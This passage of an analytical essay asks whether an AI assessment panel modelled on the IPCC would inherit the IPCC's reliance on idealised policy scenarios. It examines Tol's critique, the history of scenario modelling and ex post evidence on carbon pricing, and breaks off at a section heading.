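# An IPCC for AI: reliance on idealised policy scenarios and the review of actual outcomes

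## What does the IPCC do, and what is the charge against it?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews existing research on climate change and reports what is known to governments, without making policy. Organisations that do this kind of work are called assessment bodies, and the IPCC is the best known. Its standing is high enough that people concerned about other global problems often ask for "an IPCC" of their own. In *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Pearce and Mahony trace both the biodiversity panel of 2012 and calls for a similar panel on antimicrobial resistance to the IPCC's success. More recently, in February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

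The economist Richard Tol argues that the IPCC is seriously at fault for still judging climate policy mainly by hypothetical scenarios, even though researchers have now studied many real policies. If he is right, anyone who copies the IPCC needs to know where this fault comes from.

### How the IPCC produces a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. An earlier advisory group on greenhouse gases, set up in 1986, had little money and was arguably too removed from policymaking to have much effect. According to Pearce and Mahony, several actors, including US government departments, wanted governments to oversee an assessment with such large consequences. The new body was also meant to debate possible responses to climate change. Some developing countries objected because Western scientists dominated the field and might dictate the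 terms of climate policy. In 1990 a separate negotiating committee took over drafting a treaty, and the IPCC confined itself to scientific assessment and promised to be neutral.

The IPCC (2024) still describes its assessments as relevant to policy without prescribing it. They may set out what would happen under different scenarios, but they do not tell governments what to do. A scenario is an internally consistent description of a possible future that depends on its assumptions and is not offered as a forecast. The IPCC does no research of its own. In *Introduction to IPCC processes*, Ürge-Vorsatz (2026) explains that a review analyses and summarises the literature, while an assessment adds expert judgement to inform policy. IPCC authors therefore attach a level of confidence to each finding, based on the quality of the evidence and how far the studies agree.

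Neutrality does not obviously prevent the IPCC from reviewing the results of past policies. Under the mandate that Ürge-Vorsatz quotes, authors may deal objectively with the factors that bear on "the application of particular policies". Whether a given tax reduced emissions is a factual question, even if the answer is politically embarrassing.

The Panel itself consists of representatives of 195 member governments. They meet about twice a year and decide by consensus on the budget, the work programme, the outlines of reports and the IPCC's own rules. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that only 106 countries attended the March 2026 session in Bangkok. According to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026), a news report on the same session, the budget has come under heavy pressure since the United States withdrew.

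The Panel elects a Bureau of 34 scientists for each cycle of about seven years. The Bureau members, whom the IPCC does not pay, lead three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and Working Group III covers ways of cutting emissions. Most of the argument about past climate policy concerns Working Group III. Each group writes a report, and a Synthesis Report then combines the three. The IPCC has completed six assessments, in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, and is now working on the seventh.

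A single report takes three to four years. Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026), in *Background material*, a briefing for an IPCC workshop that the Panel itself has not endorsed, describe the process in ten steps, which come down to these:

1. Experts meet to draft an outline. The Panel amends it and agrees it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, five or six for every place. The Bureau of the working group chooses among them. The seventh assessment has 664 authors and review editors, all volunteers.
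3. The authors write a rough draft for internal use, then a first formal draft, on which outside experts comment.
4. They write a second draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most readers will see. Experts and governments comment on both.
5. They write a final draft, and governments comment once more on the summary.
6. The Panel meets to endorse the result.

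According to Ürge-Vorsatz, the three working groups of the IPCC's sixth assessment had 782 authors and received about 199,000 review comments. Authors must answer every comment on the formal drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies.

At the final meeting, the Panel "accepts" the full report, which runs to between 2,000 and 3,000 pages, with a yes or no decision. It "approves" the Summary for Policymakers, which the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* defines as discussing and agreeing it line by line. It "adopts" the Synthesis Report section by section. If approval changes the summary, the authors may adjust the underlying report to match, a step known inside the IPCC as "trickle-back".

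The official justification for this procedure is that it puts the governments that will use a report in dialogue with the scientists who wrote it. The IPCC (2024) holds that government endorsement underpins the report's authority. But *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the practice, argues that governments sometimes help to make the reports irrelevant to policy.

Power is therefore divided between scientists and governments. Scientists choose the authors and write the chapters. Governments elect the scientists who choose the authors, settle the outline, negotiate the summary, and control the money and the calendar. They disagree over whether all three working group reports must be ready in time for the second global stocktake, the review of progress under the Paris Agreement that concludes in 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists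 four proposed timetables, with the last report due between September 2028 and July 2029. On 4 December 2026, more than three years into the cycle, the Panel agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the decision on the timetable until March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

### Judging a policy before and after

Ex ante evaluation means estimating what a policy would do before anyone carries it out, usually with a model. Suppose a government plans to pay 5,000 euros to everyone who buys an electric car. An analyst assumes how strongly buyers respond to price and calculates how many more electric cars they would buy at the lower price.

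Ex post evaluation means measuring what a policy did after the government has carried it out, against an estimate of what would have happened without it. The main difficulty is estimating this counterfactual, since nobody can observe it. Some buyers of subsidised electric cars would have bought one anyway, so counting the subsidised cars overstates the subsidy's effect. The analyst has to infer how many such buyers there were, for instance by comparing sales with those in a similar region that paid no subsidy.

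The difference can be large. Tol (2022), in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, gives figures for two real subsidies: 70% of those who bought an electric car with one did not need it, and neither did 55% of those who bought a boiler. Write *s* for the payment per buyer and *f* for the share of buyers who would have bought without it. The cost of each additional purchase is then

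*s* / (1 − *f*)

If 100,000 people claim the 5,000 euros, the scheme costs 500 million euros. If *f* is zero, the policy accounts for all 100,000 cars, at 5,000 euros each. If *f* is 0.7, it added only 30,000 cars, at nearly 16,700 euros each. For the boilers, the cost per additional purchase is about 2.2 times the payment. A careful model built beforehand would also include a value for *f*, but that value would be assumed or taken from someone else's ex post study.

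Ex ante work is still necessary. A government considering something untried has only ex ante work to rely on, and a result from one country may not hold in another. The problem is continuing to use ex ante methods alone after the results are in. Ex ante scenario bias is the tendency to judge policy by idealised futures even when evidence on real policies exists.

The last clause of that definition excludes the early IPCC. When the first assessment came out in 1990, the first carbon taxes, in Finland and Poland, had only just begun, so governments had no record of climate policy to assess. With only potential policies to write about, the IPCC reasonably relied on ones that were, in Tol's words, "always stylized and often optimized". These were simplified versions of a tax or a cap, often chosen by a model as the cheapest way to reach a target.

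The lack has since eased. Skea and colleagues cite an OECD database that tracks more than a thousand climate policies, and another collection of over 30,000 national climate laws and policy documents. A list of laws does not show what the laws achieved, but Skea and colleagues also describe a growing body of research that tries to measure the effects. The excuse of 1990 therefore no longer holds, at least for the policies that researchers have studied.

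### Tol's charge

In a paper first posted in 2022 and revised in 2023, Tol argues that the IPCC has stayed on its original path because it finds it hard to criticise its member governments and itself. Governments chose and paid for past policies, and their officials sit on the Panel that negotiates the summary, whereas nobody there is answerable for a scenario of 2050. Studying how a policy turned out also invites comparison with what people expected of it, and some of those expectations came from earlier IPCC reports. From four case studies, Tol concludes that the IPCC in its current form will not manage the switch from ex ante to ex post evaluation.

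Tol co-wrote a chapter of the IPCC's fifth assessment, published in 2014, and has long criticised the organisation. He accused it of bias in *Biased Policy Advice from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2007) and treated it as a monopoly in need of regulation in *Regulating knowledge monopolies* (2011). Some of the evidence in the 2022 paper is Tol's first-hand observation, which is valuable because the official record is thin. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that, at the Bangkok session, Germany and Belgium complained that the IPCC's draft minutes do not name the speakers. But the thin record also makes Tol's observations hard for an outsider to check, and he is not a neutral witness, since he had already made up his mind about the IPCC by 2007. The claims that rest on documents therefore deserve more weight than those that rest on his memory.

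Tol is not the only critic of the scenarios. New Economic Thinking's *The role of the IPCC in assessing actionable evidence for climate policymaking* summarises a paper co-written by its founder, Terry Barker. The paper calls the IPCC's scenario process policy-prescriptive despite its aims, and blames it for promoting carbon pricing as a single remedy for everyone. This complaint differs from Tol's because it concerns the method, and would apply even if governments played no part in the summaries.

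Any neglect of past policy could also have arisen without deliberate suppression, because modelled evidence is easier for IPCC authors to use. Climate modellers have spent years organising joint exercises in which many teams run the same experiments and pool the results. Skea and colleagues say that climate researchers have no comparable framework in wide use for real-world evidence. They add that policy evaluations often appear only outside peer-reviewed journals, whereas IPCC authors are instructed to give priority to peer-reviewed work.

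The IPCC has at least taken up the problem. One aim of the February 2026 workshop for which Skea and colleagues wrote was to work out how the IPCC could assess ex post evidence. But the workshop's formal mandate kept it within the existing rules, which are overdue for review. They should be reviewed every five years, and the last major revision was in 2010–2011. In March 2026 the Panel agreed only to consider the review at future sessions, "as appropriate".

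For AI, the reasons the IPCC relies on idealised scenarios matter more than whether the charge against it is fair. A new panel might rely on scenarios because, as in 1990, few policies have run long enough to produce results, and then time alone would help. It might lack good methods for reviewing the results, which money and effort could supply. Or it might depend on governments that do not want to read about their own failures, in which case more evidence would change little. Whether an AI body would share the bias depends on which of these conditions apply to it. Such bodies are so new that much of the answer has to be inferred from how their founders designed them.

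How to get an AI body to check its reports against actual outcomes is a separate question, and the answer depends on rules about who must review an earlier report, when, and by what test. The question would arise even for an unbiased panel. Honest authors with good evidence can still write statements too vague to check, and an ordinary assessment cycle does not require their successors to check earlier reports.

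## Why do IPCC reports rest on idealised scenarios?

Governments have agreed temperature limits that run to the end of the century, and they want to know what keeping to them would involve. They cannot learn this from the record of past policy alone, so the IPCC's Working Group III relies on scenarios. The global ones come mainly from integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy, energy, land use and climate. Many of these models search for the cheapest way to reach a target, so their results are idealised well before government officials read a draft report.

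### From a story to a headline

A modelling team starts with a story about how the world might develop and turns it into numbers for population, income and technology. In the most widely used story, a "middle-of-the-road" future, world population is slightly above 9 billion in 2100. Nappo, in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (2026), notes that the UN's 2019 median projection for that year was nearly 11 billion.

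The team feeds its numbers into the model. A typical one calculates the world's output as

*Y* = *A* *K*ᵃ *L*¹⁻ᵃ

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *A* is productivity and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. Other parts of the model work out how much energy and land this output requires, and how much greenhouse gas results. A run without climate policy gives a baseline.

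Then the team adds a climate target, or a carbon price high enough to meet one. The model performs a least-cost optimisation, which means choosing the set of actions that meets the target at the lowest total modelled cost. In a model that solves for the whole century at once, the quantity to minimise is

Σ *C*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

where *C*ₜ is the cost in year *t* and *r* is the discount rate, which gives less weight to later costs. Other models solve one period at a time, and those that also allow for imperfect markets tend to give higher costs.

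The models behind Working Group III's reports take a climate target as given, so they don't show whether the target is a good one. Economists such as William Nordhaus have built models that weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, but history is a poor guide to the damage at temperatures nobody has experienced. Taking the target as given avoids having to estimate that damage.

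The team can then send its results to a shared database. The call for scenarios for the IPCC's sixth assessment stayed open for 22 months and brought in 2,266 scenarios with global data, according to Kikstra (2022). IPCC authors checked whether each one included the basic information needed and whether its figures for recent emissions and energy use were close to the historical record. About three quarters passed, and 1,202 also met the further criteria for estimating the warming each would lead to. The full database, hosted by the Austrian research institute IIASA, also includes national and sectoral scenarios, which bring the total to 3,131 (IIASA, 2022).

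IPCC authors convert the surviving scenarios to a common format, fill in missing gases, and run simple climate models to estimate the warming in each. They sort the scenarios by temperature and publish statistics for each group, some of which become headlines. The Summary for Policymakers of the sixth assessment stated that in modelled pathways limiting warming to 1.5°C, emissions peak "at the latest before 2025". Nappo explains that it gave this date because no scenario in the database reached the goal with a later peak.

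The sentence describes only a collection of model runs. Nappo warns that the averages and ranges in the collection don't measure probability, because the models are partly derived from the same earlier models and a team may submit as many scenarios as it likes. The finding about the peak rests instead on the fact that many teams explored different routes, some with delayed action, and none found a later peak that worked. This is evidence, but its strength depends on how independent the teams were and which runs they submitted. About two dozen models supplied the global scenarios, some of them far more than others, and around 90% of the scenarios used the middle-of-the-road storyline. A team whose model cannot meet a strict target under pessimistic assumptions has no successful run to submit, so the scenarios that meet strict targets tend to have optimistic assumptions.

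The IPCC knew about this last problem. For the sixth assessment, it scored each scenario that met the Paris goals on how far the scenario's pace of change exceeded anything in the historical record. It found that the social and institutional changes in these scenarios posed greater difficulties than the technology or geology.

### What the cheapest solution leaves out

Suppose two countries must together cut 60 tonnes of emissions, and each extra tonne costs more than the one before. After *q* tonnes of cuts, the next tonne costs about *q* in the first country and 2*q* in the second. Adding up these marginal costs gives a total cost of *q*²/2 in the first country and *q*² in the second.

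The total cost is lowest when the marginal costs are equal, since otherwise moving a tonne of cuts to the country with the lower marginal cost would save money. The first country should therefore cut twice as much as the second, 40 tonnes compared with 20, at a total cost of 800 + 400 = 1,200. A carbon price of 40 in both countries would have the same result, because each would keep cutting until the next tonne cost more than 40. Modellers can therefore start from either a target or a price.

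Now suppose voters in the first country will accept a cut of only 10 tonnes. To meet the target, the second country has to cut 50, and the total cost is 50 + 2,500 = 2,550, more than double the optimum. The last tonne cut in the second country costs 100, while the first country could cut another for about 10. If the second country refuses to cut more than its original 20 tonnes, the total cost is only 450, but the two countries together cut 30 tonnes, half the target.

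A modeller could enter the political limit of 10 as a constraint, and the model would then return 2,550. Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*, make this point about the full-sized models, which many of them build or work with. When a scenario framework leaves out institutions, geopolitics and the sharing of effort, the models tend to default to minimising cost, though they could include such constraints if the framework prescribed them. The difficulty is knowing what numbers to enter. To estimate how much the first country will do, and at what cost, a modeller would have to look at what its policies have done so far. Ex post evaluation could therefore improve the scenarios, though it could also take space from them in a report.

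In *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, Tol writes that ex ante studies typically consider the best possible policy in a market whose only flaw is climate change, whereas ex post studies find that actual policy is "a crummy third-best". The best possible policy is by definition the cheapest, so Tol infers that the cost estimates in IPCC reports are too low. The two-country example shows how that could happen even if the modellers got every technology cost right.

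It also separates where the cuts happen from who pays for them. Suppose a treaty requires each country to cut 30 tonnes but lets them trade. The second country would pay the first 400 to cut 10 tonnes on its behalf, at 40 a tonne. The cuts would still be 40 and 20 tonnes, but the first country would bear a cost of 400 and the second 800. Without the payment, the first would bear 800 and the second 400. The total is 1,200 either way, so both cases score the same in a model that minimises total cost.

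The difference matters a great deal if the first country is poor. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures* (2025) criticises the sixth assessment's scenarios on these grounds, finding that the poorest regions bear the heaviest burden of near-term cuts and that the risk of hunger rises in the stricter 1.5°C scenarios. Tol and the foundation have very different politics, and Tol thinks the targets themselves are too strict, but both object to judging a policy by its cost in a world that carries it out perfectly. Pachauri and colleagues concede much of the foundation's case. They call cost minimisation a normative choice and note that most of the modelling groups are in Europe, North America and Japan.

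### How the IPCC stopped making its own scenarios

The IPCC began making scenarios because climate modellers needed estimates of future emissions. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a scholarly book on the IPCC, traces how the scenarios changed from one assessment to the next.

| Family | Developed | Who built it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA90 | 1988–1990 | An IPCC expert group | Four emission scenarios for climate models |
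| IS92 | 1991–1994 | Modellers, at the IPCC's request | Six scenarios without climate policy, covering the full range of greenhouse gases |
| SRES | 1996–2000 | A 50-author IPCC team, with an open call to researchers | 40 scenarios without climate policy, built on four storylines |
| RCP | 2005–2010 | The modelling community | Four pathways for the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap |
| SSP | 2010–2016 | The modelling community | Five storylines about society |

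SRES stands for the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios, RCP for Representative Concentration Pathways and SSP for Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. The number in each RCP's name is the extra energy trapped in 2100, in watts per square metre, so RCP2.6 is a low-emission future and RCP8.5 a very high-emission one. Modellers combine an SSP storyline with one of these levels, then use a model to calculate which policies would lead from the storyline to that level.

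The change in authorship between SRES and the RCPs followed a dispute over how to compare countries' incomes. In 2003 Castles and Henderson, whom Tol calls well-respected statisticians, objected that the SRES scenarios used market exchange rates. A dollar's worth of local currency usually buys more in a poor country than a dollar buys in a rich one, so market rates make poor countries look poorer than they are. This matters because the scenarios assumed that incomes would eventually converge. If a poor country's average income is 1,000 dollars at market rates, or 3,000 dollars adjusted for prices, it has to grow thirtyfold on the first measure but only tenfold on the second to reach a rich country's present income of 30,000 dollars. Growth on the first measure seems to imply far higher emissions.

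The critique was right about the accounting but overstated the consequences. Emissions depend on how much fuel people burn, and modellers fit the link between income and energy use to past data. If they change how they measure income, they must also refit that link. Suppose energy use rises tenfold as the poor country catches up. A 1% rise in income then goes with a rise in energy use of about 0.68% if income is measured at market rates, or 1% on the corrected measure. Both versions of the model give the same emissions. According to Tol, several papers, including one of Tol's own, established this between 2004 and 2006.

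Tol is more critical of how the IPCC and its leading figures responded. They first played down the problem, then ridiculed and attacked the critics, and only later admitted that the accounting could be improved. Some models in the sixth assessment's database no longer report income at market exchange rates. Tol blames the original error on the small number of economists among the scenario builders, and says an undergraduate could have spotted it.

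By 2005 the IPCC was discussing whether it should make scenarios. Nappo quotes a workshop report from that year, which recorded a concern that the IPCC would have a conflict of interest if it was "both creating and assessing scenarios". In 2006 the IPCC handed the work to researchers. It kept control of the baselines for the fourth assessment but gave that up from the fifth onward.

The separation is less clear in practice. Modellers founded the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) to coordinate the new scenarios. Two of its three founders had written for SRES, and according to *Scenarios*, most leaders of modelling groups have been IPCC authors. Tol says that the arms in this arm's-length arrangement "are not very long". Tol also says that the scenarios have the IPCC's legitimacy without its constraints, and calls this deliberate. The overlap is documented, but the claim of intent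 rests on Tol's word. In a small field, few people are qualified to assess the work, and most of them also produce it.

The overlap continues in the current cycle. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, by Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, sets out the newest family of scenarios, for the next round of climate model experiments. Jarmo Kikstra, one of the co-authors, also signed an open letter inviting scenarios for the IPCC's seventh assessment. IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* lists it as a letter from that assessment's authors. The seven new scenarios have warming in 2100 of between 1.6°C and 3.3°C. The range for the previous family was 1.5°C to 4.7°C, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, so modellers do revise their scenarios, though slowly.

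### Rising incomes and no wars

Tol argues that the SSPs kept three features of the earlier scenario families. Incomes converge, population grows independently of the economy, and there are no wars. Tol attributes the treatment of population to disciplines failing to work together, since demographers' models are separate from the rest. Tol thinks the other two features have a political explanation. Developing countries are a majority on the Panel, and a report that projected stagnation in some of them might seem to accept that their governments will fail, while one that forecast a civil war would be worse.

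The political explanation fits the early scenario families better than the SSPs, which researchers built outside the IPCC and the Panel did not negotiate. Tol cites no document in which a government asked for faster growth or fewer wars. Tol does cite a 1992 study on convergence, but it cannot cover the decades since. Pachauri and colleagues report that some critics want stronger convergence in the scenarios because they think poor countries should have more room to develop. They agree with Tol, though, that modellers seldom question continuous economic growth.

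The claim about war needs some qualification, because one of the five SSP storylines, "regional rivalry", describes what Nappo calls severe regional conflict. But few teams use it, and the middle-of-the-road story dominates the database. Nappo also defends smooth scenarios, up to a point, as a kind of average over many possible histories. A scenario written before 2020 could have got the trend in European emissions right without including the pandemic or the war in Ukraine. This defence works for shocks that even out over time, but it is much weaker for strategies that depend on decades of international cooperation. Such a strategy, for example one that requires large early investment in nuclear power, might work badly in a divided world. Governments planning for a divided world have few scenarios to draw on.

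### How a model's solution became an expectation

Negative emissions technologies remove carbon dioxide from the air. The most important one in the scenarios is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station burns them, and its operators capture the gas and bury it. In 2005 an IPCC report described BECCS as a new concept that had received little analysis. By 2013 negative emissions were central to nearly all of the fifth assessment's scenarios that kept warming to 2°C, according to *Opening Up the Climate Policy Envelope*, a critical essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

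Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The politics of anticipation*, describe a 2007 expert meeting that had to choose the lowest of the new RCPs from two candidates, 2.9 and 2.6 watts per square metre. Only one team had produced a 2.6 pathway, and that team regarded it as exploratory. The pathway required deep emissions cuts for several decades and then a huge expansion of BECCS. Some participants argued that leaving it out would itself be prescriptive, because that would remove a possible future, and the policies leading to it, from consideration. Policymakers, especially in the European Union, were also asking for a low pathway.

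The organisers set up a committee to check whether the 2.6 pathway was technically sound and whether other teams could reproduce it. Four teams did, all giving BECCS a central role. The committee acknowledged that the assumptions about technology and institutions would be very hard to achieve, but the pathway met its criteria and became RCP2.6. Beck and Mahony observe that the builders of the SRES scenarios had asked whether a future was socially plausible, whereas the RCPs were tested for internal logic and reproducibility. The change was meant partly to distance the IPCC from messy social questions, but it also allowed more speculative futures.

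Discounting helps explain why a least-cost model relies so much on later removal. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs 100 dollars, and removing a tonne in 50 years will cost 300. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the later removal costs only about 26 dollars in today's money, so the model postpones action. With the same technology but a rate of 1%, it costs about 182 dollars, so cutting now is cheaper. Pachauri and colleagues confirm that high discount rates generally favour delay and carbon removal, while low ones favour early cuts.

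RCP2.6 appeared to show that the world could still limit warming to 2°C. Beck and Mahony argue that this evidence informed the Paris Agreement of 2015 and gave political respectability to the idea of overshooting a target and later removing the excess carbon dioxide. They call this the "world-making" power of scenarios. A scenario built to explore what was possible became part of the case for a target, which then seemed to require BECCS. Yet the Paris Agreement does not mention BECCS, and the Issues in Science and Technology essay says that no government had debated its merits. The essay gives a median removal of 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the newer scenarios, compared with fossil fuel emissions of about 37 billion tonnes in 2017, and says that full deployment would need land one and a half times the area of India.

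Beck and Mahony's account shows that the scenario preceded the policy debate and shaped its terms, but not what governments would have agreed to without RCP2.6. Policy also influenced the scenarios. The essay quotes a 2010 paper by Tavoni and Tol, who found that demand for stricter targets had pushed modellers towards more optimistic assumptions about the available technologies, which lowered the apparent cost. Governments asked whether an ambitious target was possible, modellers found a set of assumptions under which it was, and governments could then adopt the target on scientific advice. This sequence didn't require anyone to lie or suppress anything, but evidence about how fast governments had actually been cutting emissions or building carbon storage could have interrupted it.

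### The modellers' reply and the proposals for reform

Modellers object that critics treat scenarios as forecasts. A scenario describes the path emissions would follow if population, technology and policy developed in a certain way. The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Guided Exploration*, an introduction to the modelling community's new public database, compares the database to an atlas and says that it does not show which scenario will happen. Nappo adds that the carbon price in a scenario usually stands in for whatever mix of policies would work best. Modellers use a carbon price because it is easy to simulate. The sixth assessment stated that packages of regulations, subsidies and incentives tend to be more effective than a single instrument.

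The second argument for shared scenarios is that they let researchers compare their work. A hydrologist estimating floods and an economist estimating the cost of replacing power stations can start from the same assumed future, so their results will fit together. Researchers can also compare scenarios within a single model. Nappo describes two such scenarios from the sixth assessment that both limit warming to 1.5°C. One assumes a shift towards sustainable development, and the other relies on renewables in a world where countries cooperate only partly. The first is considerably cheaper, which suggests that cooperation and early action save money. A collection of expert essays about the future would not allow such a comparison.

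This is a good answer to anyone who faults a scenario because the future turned out differently, but it answers Tol less well. Researchers can compare the condition "if governments carry out this policy at least cost" with experience, and if governments never do so, the scenario is a limited guide to what they should expect. Users also forget the conditions. *Scenarios* reports that researchers often took one high-emission IS92 scenario as their baseline, despite explicit advice to use the whole set. Beck and Mahony accept that modellers try to explain the limits of their work, but place part of the responsibility on the institutions that pass it on, including the IPCC.

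Nappo compares the two main ways researchers have proposed to improve the collection. Peters and colleagues, in *AR6 scenarios database* (2023), argue that the present method favours particular models and that the results may have limited statistical meaning. They would borrow from Working Group I, where an overseeing body plans joint experiments in advance and specifies which runs each team should provide. Such a body could ask every team to model a world of regional conflict, or commission an exercise on fairness between regions. The drawback is political, because somebody would have to choose the questions, and the IPCC gave up making scenarios to avoid that kind of responsibility. Peters and colleagues would therefore still accept individual submissions.

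The alternative is a "living" database that researchers can see and check as it grows. They would notice gaps in time to fill them, and IPCC authors would have less to do in the few months between receiving the data and finishing a draft. But Nappo thinks that access alone gives a team no particular reason to fill a gap, and that teams that can see one another's results might adjust their own to match. The argument behind findings such as the 2025 peak depends on teams reaching the same result independently, so such adjustments would undermine it. Nappo does not choose between the proposals. In Nappo's view, any reform must take account of the IPCC's political position as well as the quality of the statistics.

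The seventh assessment is moving towards a living database. Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7* explains that scenarios will become public when the related paper is accepted, whereas the sixth assessment's database stayed closed until the report came out. Submission is voluntary, the IPCC did not issue the call, and the assessment's authors will decide what to use. Teams had until 29 September 2026 to submit scenarios for the first formal draft. The organisers particularly wanted scenarios that depart from the middle of the road or explore equity or overshoot, all gaps that critics had identified. The relevant chapter's own call, IPCC's *Open letter on projected futures in the context of sustainable development*, also asks for qualitative futures.

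Other work concerns how to judge scenarios already in the collection. Beath (2025) compares them on seven dimensions, including economic feasibility, environmental sustainability and fairness between regions, so that an assessment can pick contrasting examples. The current criteria of the modelling consortium IAMC allow global figures to differ from the historical record by up to 20% and flag doubts about feasibility separately. *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways* applies this kind of screening to more than 1,500 scenarios produced since the sixth assessment. Only a minority still fit the trends of 2015 to 2025, and 162 remain after checks on feasibility, plausibility and sustainability. These checks compare scenarios with actual emissions and energy use but do not measure which policies caused the changes, so a scenario can pass them and still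 assume a carbon tax that works far better than any real one has.

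## How have IPCC projections compared with what happened?

Researchers can compare parts of a conditional scenario with what happened, though they can't judge the whole scenario right or wrong. They can check how strongly emissions respond to a carbon price, how fast incomes and coal use grow, what solar panels cost, and how much the planet warms for a given amount of greenhouse gas. These comparisons show errors in both directions, and the projections have been most accurate on the last of these.

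### Carbon prices in models and in practice

Tol compared 24 models from the sixth assessment's database with five studies of how real carbon prices affected emissions, using the percentage by which emissions fall for each dollar of the price per tonne. The models range from 0.0042% (ICES) to 4.8% (COFFEE), while three of the five studies give about 0.12%. If those three are right, 21 of the models overestimate how much a carbon price cuts emissions, two underestimate it and one is about right.

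The count supports Tol's view that the models describe policy at its best. But the models' figures also vary widely. The highest is more than 1,000 times the lowest, while both are within a factor of about 40 of the three studies' figures.

At a price of 50 dollars a tonne, these figures imply a cut of 0.21% in ICES, 6% in the three studies and 240% in COFFEE. A country could in principle cut its net emissions by more than 100% by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, but a 240% cut would mean removing 1.4 times as much as it would otherwise have emitted. The absurd result comes from multiplying the response per dollar by 50, when a low carbon price pays for the cheapest cuts and each further dollar usually buys less than the one before. A response of 4.8% per dollar would leave no emissions to cut once the price reached about 21 dollars.

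A more sensible rule is that each dollar removes the same share of whatever emissions remain. If *E*₀ is emissions without a carbon price, emissions at price *p* are then

*E* = *E*₀ × exp(−*bp*)

where *b* is the response to the first dollar. With *b* at 4.8%, a price of 50 dollars cuts emissions by 91%. With *b* at 0.12%, the cut is 5.8%, almost the same as before. The linear measure is therefore adequate for small responses and useless for large ones.

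The comparison also depends on the prices involved. If a model run uses a price of several hundred dollars and a real scheme charges ten, the model will look less responsive per dollar because the cheapest cuts come first. Most of the models look too responsive despite this, which would strengthen Tol's finding. On the other hand, a model may apply its price to the whole economy for decades, while ex post studies mostly cover part of an economy in the first years of a scheme. People need time to replace boilers and power stations, so some of the gap between models and studies may reflect the shorter period studied rather than optimism in the models.

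Much more evidence is now available than Tol's five studies. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, began with 16,748 papers and pooled the results of 80 evaluations covering 21 carbon pricing schemes. A systematic review finds, selects and weighs studies by a published protocol, which makes it harder to pick only the convenient ones.

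On average, introducing a carbon price cut emissions by 10.4% compared with what would have happened without it. That figure is probably too high, because researchers and journals tend to publish statistically significant results, and a small study usually has to find a large effect to reach significance. When Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues kept only the estimates with adequate statistical power, about 30% of the total, the average fell to 6.8% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 8.1%). They judged 46% of the studies to have a medium or high risk of bias, but excluding those barely changed the average. At least 17 of the 21 schemes reduced emissions. An earlier, widely cited review, which had no formal method for combining results, had put the effect at between zero and 2%.

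These are effects of having a carbon price at all, so they don't translate directly into Tol's measure, but a rough conversion is still useful. The fourth column of the table is the measured cut divided by the average price during the years studied, in 2010 dollars. The last column is that result multiplied by the share of emissions the scheme covers, assuming that emissions outside the scheme did not change. In an emissions trading scheme, the government limits total emissions and firms trade permits, and the permit price is the carbon price.

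| Scheme | Average price | Measured cut | Cut per dollar | Share of emissions covered | Cut per dollar, all emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU emissions trading | $20 | 7.3% | 0.37% | 38% | 0.14% |
| British Columbia carbon tax | $18 | 5.4% | 0.30% | 70% | 0.21% |
| Chinese pilot trading schemes | under $8 | 13.1% | over 1.6% | 24–40% | over 0.39% |
| Northeastern US power stations | $3 | 21% | 7% | 14% | 0.98% |

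The European figure is close to Tol's 0.12%, so Tol's benchmark is reasonable for the largest of the well-studied schemes. The other schemes' figures are higher. A model that gives 0.2% per dollar is too optimistic by Tol's benchmark but about right for British Columbia. Without the coverage adjustment, the American scheme's figure is higher than even COFFEE's.

These results don't show that a three-dollar price is unusually powerful. The American scheme, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, started at about the same time as the shale boom made natural gas cheap, and power companies in the participating states moved away from dirtier fuels faster than those elsewhere. In China, cuts were cheaper to make, and firms may have taken the pilot schemes as a sign that the government was serious. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found that the level of the price did not explain why some schemes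 cut emissions more than others. About 91% of the variation in price was between schemes, which also differ in many other ways, and only 9% was within a scheme over time. Raising the price in one place probably cuts emissions further, as it did in Sweden and the United Kingdom. But dividing emissions cuts by the price is a poor way to compare places, which weakens Tol's count of 21 optimistic models, though the direction of that result may well be right.

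The review also found large gaps in the evidence. Of the 38 schemes operating by 2015, 18 had no evaluation, and fewer than ten studies covered schemes with average prices above 30 dollars. The strict scenarios depend on high carbon prices, for which there is the least evidence. Still, dozens of studies of schemes other than the European one already existed when the researchers searched in March 2022. Working Group III's sixth assessment report, published a month later, gave a figure for the emissions cut by only the European scheme.

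### What came before the largest cuts

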